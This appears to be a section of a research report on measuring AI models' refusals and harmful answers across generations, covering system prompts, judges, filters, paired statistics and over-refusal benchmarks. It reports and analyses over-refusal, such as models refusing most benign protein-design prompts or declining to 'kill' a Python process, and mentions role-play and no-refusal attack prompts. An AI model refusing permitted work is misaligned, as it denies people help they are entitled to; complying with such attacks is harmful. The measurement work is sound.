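*System prompts.* A system prompt can change refusal rates by more than most of the gaps in developers' system cards. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's refusal rate on unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%. It also raised refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. If a tester used that prompt on only one of two identical models, their measured refusal rates on unsafe requests would differ by almost 20 points.

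Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, looked at what such prompts change. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt and separated two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the refusal rate on harmful requests, F is the refusal rate on harmless ones, and z converts a rate to its position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes the two kinds of request, and a lower c means it refuses more readily overall.

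System prompts mostly affected c. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests and 0.553 under prompts that told it to prioritize answering, and it was higher under the second kind for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the study's averages, this increase in c lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 82% to 74%. The result is less certain for the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 requests each.

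Leaving out the system prompt is the simplest way to treat two generations alike, but users of a commercial service may never use the model that way. Testers can instead repeat part of the test under several prompts, as *RefusalBench* (2026) did for questions about biological research. It fixed four alternatives in advance, including one with no system prompt. Some models have no separate place for a system prompt. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) left one such model out of its system-prompt comparison, on the grounds that putting the instruction in the user's message is not directly comparable.

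Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and the effect on safety varies. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries, with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Anthropic found the opposite for Claude Opus 4, which handled harmful requests slightly better when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have little effect on how models word their refusals. When Li and colleagues ran four models with reasoning off and on, the frequency of the features they tracked, such as apologies, changed by only 2 percentage points on average. A tester who compares an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it should run the newer one both ways, because otherwise the measured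 gap will include the effect of reasoning.

*Response length.* Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured attack success rate falls as the model is allowed to write more. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that errors by the judge cause this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful response would seldom make it harmless. If they are right, a newer generation that writes longer responses could appear safer only because the judge makes different errors on long texts. If a strict length limit also covers a reasoning model's reasoning, the model may reach the limit before it starts to answer, and the test will record a safe response.

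*Hosted filters.* Testers differ in how they count requests blocked by a developer's or platform's filter. *Enmo Safety* counted 59 blocked requests as refusals. Li and colleagues, who accessed their models through a commercial service, left out the 2% of requests that a filter had blocked.

Neither choice shows how the model would have answered. If a newer generation gives harmful help on 8 of 400 requests and a filter blocks another 8, its rate of harmful help without the filter could be from 2.0% to 4.0%. A tester couldn't tell whether that rate is higher than the 3% measured for an older generation with no filter.

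### How many prompts does a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison sends the same prompts to both generations, with the same settings and the same judging procedure. It should also use a statistical test for paired data, because a request that one model answers is often one that the other answers too. McNemar's test is the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. It ignores the requests on which the two models agree and asks whether the disagreements favour one of them:

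χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests on which only the older model gave harmful help, and c is the number on which only the newer one did. If the models were equally safe, b and c would differ only by chance. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 0.05 level, though an exact version of the test is better when b + c is small.

Suppose the older model gives harmful help on 20 of 400 requests and the newer one on 10, with 8 requests in common. Then only the older model helps on 12 requests (b), and only the newer one helps on 2 (c). This makes χ² 100/14, or about 7.1, and the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.013. A test that treats the two sets of responses as unrelated gives about 0.06, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only in the paired test.

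For two unrelated sets of responses, the approximate number of prompts needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To separate 1% from 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 prompts per model. HarmBench's 400 requests can reliably separate 1% only from about 4%.

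Pairing reduces the number if the two models tend to fail on the same requests. With d for the share of requests on which they disagree and δ for the difference between their rates, the paired version is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

| Overlap between failures, with rates of 1% and 2% | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | About 2,300 |
| Half of the safer model's failures are shared | About 1,600 |
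| All of the safer model's failures are shared | About 800 |

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, so a set with near-duplicates needs more prompts. Asking each question ten times gives a better estimate of each model's rate on those requests, but not on requests outside the set, so it can't replace asking ten times as many questions. Fiedler's approach handles both complications by drawing repeated random samples of whole test items, keeping the two models' results for each item together, and measuring how much the gap varies. For a set with duplicates, the tester would draw whole groups of near-identical requests.

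None of these tests detects a biased judge. The false 24-point gap between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is nearly six times its standard error, so it would have been highly significant under any of them. Using more prompts would only have made the false gap look more certain.

Having people read some of the responses is a better safeguard, and it takes little work when rates are low. In the McNemar example, the judge flagged 30 responses in total. Two people could label these in an afternoon without knowing which model wrote them. They would also need to label a random sample of unflagged responses from each model to find out whether the judge misses more harm in one generation than in the other.

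## Does more refusal mean more safety?

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests, but it would be useless. To tell such a model from one that recognizes harm, a tester has to send harmless requests too and count how many the model refuses. Refusing a harmless or legitimate request is called over-refusal.

The harmless requests should closely resemble the harmful ones. If they were everyday questions about grammar or recipes, a model that refused anything containing the word "kill" would seem to judge every request correctly. XSTest therefore includes 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, many of them worded similarly.

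### Youden's J for refusals

Youden's J, used earlier to describe a judge's accuracy, can also combine a model's two refusal rates:

J = H − F

As before, H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. Suppose a tester sends each of two models 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Model A refuses 190 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, while model B refuses 198 and 80.

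Model A: 95% − 5% = 0.90

Model B: 99% − 40% = 0.59

Model A is much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although model B looks safer on the harmful requests alone. A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0.

J falls by the same amount whether a model refuses one more percentage point of harmless requests or answers one more percentage point of harmful ones. Whether this equal weighting is reasonable depends on how bad the harm is.

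### Matched prompts in biology

*RefusalBench* applies J to 19 models, using 141 prompts about computational protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set describes one task with three different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. The researchers label the three levels benign, borderline and dual-use, where "dual-use" means the work could serve legitimate or harmful ends. They sent each prompt five times, and three judge models classified the responses.

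A separate set contains 15 requests for help making something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these requests, but their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3.0% to 91.5%. The table shows six of the eight, plus Llama 3.3 70B for comparison.

| Model | Clearly dangerous, refused | Dual-use, refused | Benign, refused | J (dual-use) | J (clearly dangerous) |
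|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, yet its J is close to that of Llama 3.3 70B, which refuses almost nothing.

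The two versions of J differ because they use different prompts to measure H. The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts, while *RefusalBench*'s online leaderboard uses the clearly dangerous ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 on the paper's version and 0.92 on the leaderboard's.

The choice matters because refusing a dual-use prompt is not always right. These prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might help neutralize it. Someone who thinks a model should help with such work would see Gemini's low refusal rate as a strength. The version of J based on clearly dangerous requests avoids this dispute, but it uses only 15 prompts and leaves out the difficult cases.

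### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7

*RefusalBench* also compares three successive releases of Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts. The refusal rates in the table come from the paper's frozen version 1.1 data.

| Level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change came entirely with Opus 4.7. Going by the majority of the five responses to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of those 23 prompts were benign. McNemar's test gives a χ² of 23, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

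The size of the change is less certain because each benign rate comes from 47 different prompts, not 141. If the five responses to each prompt count as one observation, the Wilson intervals are about 21% to 47% for Opus 4.5 and 63% to 86% for Opus 4.7.

All three releases refused 100% of the dual-use prompts, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23 only because they refused more of the benign prompts. A tester who sent only the dual-use prompts would have seen no difference between the releases.

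#### Model or filter?

A filter outside the model may have caused much of the change. In the test with 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every Anthropic refusal was a notice that a filter had blocked the content, rather than a written reply. In a smaller run with different system prompts, the overwhelming majority of Anthropic refusals were also filter notices.

In that smaller run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt tested. By contrast, Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate rose from 0% with no system prompt to 86.7% with one that told it to refuse when in doubt. A filter that ignores the system prompt would explain why the Anthropic models' results didn't change.

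The paper also points out that 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals in the main test had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test procedure automatically assigned that reason to filtered responses.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections as a precaution to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* says that model's filters target extended weapons-related workflows and are not meant to block general scientific discussion. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users complained after the release of Opus 4.7 that an updated filter was blocking harmless requests.

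The comparison therefore shows that the service became more restrictive, but not that the model itself learned to refuse more.

The filter also seems to respond to more than the names of dangerous organisms. When prompts involved human proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. The researchers suggest that refusals depend on how directly someone could use the result, though they didn't reword the prompts to check whether particular words triggered the refusals.

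The increase had partly reversed by the next release. Opus 4.8 has a benign refusal rate of 57% on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, still well above Opus 4.5's. Two of the three judges had changed by then, but this should matter little if most of the refusals came from filters, because filtered responses bypass the judges.

### Over-refusal and harm across model families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful help (r = −0.03). This suggests that over-refusal is not simply a side effect of safety.

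OR-Bench tests models on a large set of harmless prompts that look risky and on 655 toxic prompts. Airavata 7B did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and responding unsafely to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen2.5 7B did well on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but responded unsafely to 29.7% of the toxic ones.

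Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that both tendencies vary less within a model family than between families. They base this mainly on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-generated statements, roughly half of them hateful, about 13 demographic groups. The table also includes their OR-Bench figures for the same models.

| Model | Harmless refused, ToxiGen | Unsafe responses, ToxiGen | Harmless refused, OR-Bench | Unsafe responses, OR-Bench |
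|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6% | 0.03% | 10.4% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 0.05% | 11.1% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 0.11% | 3.7% | 0.46% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 3.2% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 4.30% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.7% | 0.02% | 2.9% | 0.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.16% |

On ToxiGen, every Llama model refuses more harmless prompts than every Qwen model. The Qwen rates barely change, but the Llama rates rise from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 17.1% for Llama 3, then fall to 8.6% for Llama 3.1. The paper's text describes a rise from 6.6% to 8.6% and doesn't mention the 17.1%. With only three models per family, the difference between the families isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for unsafe responses).

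ToxiGen is also a poor basis for conclusions about harmful requests in general. Its prompts are statements about people, not requests for malware or weapons, and nearly every model responds safely to them, so the benchmark is close to saturated. Even the DeepSeek model that failed on 29.7% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts failed on only 0.2% of ToxiGen's. On OR-Bench, the rate of unsafe responses falls from 4.30% for Qwen1.5 to 0.16% for Qwen2.5, but almost none of this change appears in the ToxiGen results.

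The figures for over-refusal are much more reliable than those for harm, because the two judge models Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but much less on unsafe responses (r = 0.36). For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the rate of unsafe responses was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

Some of the mistaken refusals look like reactions to wording. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a message from a user who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Llama 2 responded to the XSTest question about killing a Python process by declining to help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

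### Answering the safe part

A developer can reduce over-refusal by training a model to answer only the safe part of a request. OpenAI calls this approach safe completion and describes it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Conventional refusal training teaches a model to answer or refuse based on whether the request is acceptable. Safe-completion training instead scores the response, penalizing unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding help, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative.

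A model trained this way might respond to a request for a keylogger by explaining how to detect one and why secret monitoring is often illegal, without providing any code. This answer gives no usable help with spying, even though it isn't a refusal.

This can lower the refusal rate without increasing harm. In the following invented example, two generations each respond to 100 dual-use requests.

| Response | Older generation | Newer generation |
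|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 15 |
| Safe partial answer | 5 | 55 |
| Safe full answer | 25 | 22 |
| Answer with harmful detail | 10 | 8 |

From the older generation to the newer one, the refusal rate falls from 60% to 15%, while the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 8%. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would report that the attack success rate rose from 40% to 85%, making the newer generation look about twice as dangerous when it is slightly safer.

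OpenAI reports that safe completion made GPT-5 safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. An ordinary attack success rate would not show the drop in severity, because it counts a slightly harmful answer and a catastrophic one equally. These are OpenAI's own findings, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in more than its safety training.

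Partial answers also carry risks, because a model may misjudge which details are dangerous, and a user could combine safe-looking answers to several questions. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of dual-use prompts, 17.0% and 14.0%. But Gemini answered only 16.2% of the prompts in full and 64.3% in part, while MiniMax answered 64.7% in full. Gemini's partial answers need checking because they could be good safe completions or complete instructions with a warning attached. *RefusalBench* has not yet examined what they contain.

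Later work has also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests a model should and shouldn't refuse, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If this method works, it would improve the responses without necessarily changing the refusal rate.

### Fewer refusals with more harm

Refusals can also fall while harm increases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* tested two generations of four model lines on the same 726 prompts, half text-only and half with an image. People rated how harmful each response was.

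| Older and newer model | Change in stock refusals | ASR, older | ASR, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fewer | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | Fewer | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | Slightly fewer | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | More | 39% | 34% |

Stock refusals fell for GPT, Claude and Pixtral. The rate of harmful responses rose for GPT and Claude but fell for Pixtral, so refusal rates alone would not have predicted how it changed.

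This study compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while OpenAI compared it with o3, so the GPT result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account of GPT-5. The study's 726 prompts also weren't direct requests, because they used attack strategies such as role-play and instructions not to refuse. GPT-5's whole increase in attack success rate (ASR) came from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%.

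Seventeen people rated the study's older models and 12 rated the newer ones, so stricter raters could explain part of an increase. The main text and the appendix also give different ASRs for the older models. For GPT-4o, the main text reports 6.7% with images and 4.3% on text alone. The table uses the appendix figures because they match the changes the study reports. The increase for GPT would be larger with the main text's figures.

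### When a developer might accept over-refusal

For the most serious harms, a developer may reasonably accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one harmful answer. Anthropic made this argument when it released Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected its filters to block many legitimate questions and knew this would frustrate biologists, but accepted this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

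The cost depends on how rare harmful requests are. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, and a stricter filter raises the two refusal rates from H₁ and F₁ to H₂ and F₂, then

extra mistaken refusals per harmful answer prevented = [(1 − π) × (F₂ − F₁)] / [π × (H₂ − H₁)]

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a stricter filter raises the share of harmful requests refused (H) from 95% to 99% and the share of harmless requests refused (F) from 5% to 30%. J (H minus F) falls from 0.90 to 0.69, which looks clearly worse. If every harmful request that isn't refused gets a harmful answer, the stricter filter refuses about 62,500 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That would be absurd for preventing a rude joke, but perhaps not for preventing help with a weapon that could kill millions.

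Refusing more benign prompts is justified only if the stricter filter prevents some harm. *RefusalBench* found no such benefit for Opus 4.7, because refusals of dual-use and clearly dangerous prompts were already at 100% when the model began refusing more benign ones. The stricter filter might still catch disguised requests that the old one missed, but *RefusalBench* tested no attacks. To justify the extra refusals, Anthropic would need to show that the filter prevented more harmful answers under attack.

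Mistaken refusals can also reduce safety. Some of the work they block may be defensive, such as research on treatments. A frustrated biologist might switch to a model with weaker safeguards, such as Mistral Large 3, which refused only one of 75 clearly dangerous requests. In automated research, a refusal at any step can stop the whole process. If a model independently refused each step of a five-step task 32.9% of the time, which is Opus 4.5's refusal rate on benign requests, it would finish the task only about 14% of the time.

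Developers can reduce the harm a filter does to legitimate users without removing it. Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. A tester who doesn't notice the switch could mistake that model's response for Fable 5's. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that Anthropic later rewrote its biology filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, but kept a safety margin that still blocks some low-risk questions. Anthropic also plans to give vetted researchers more access.

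For the next release, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows the new model to help users find software vulnerabilities but not exploit them.
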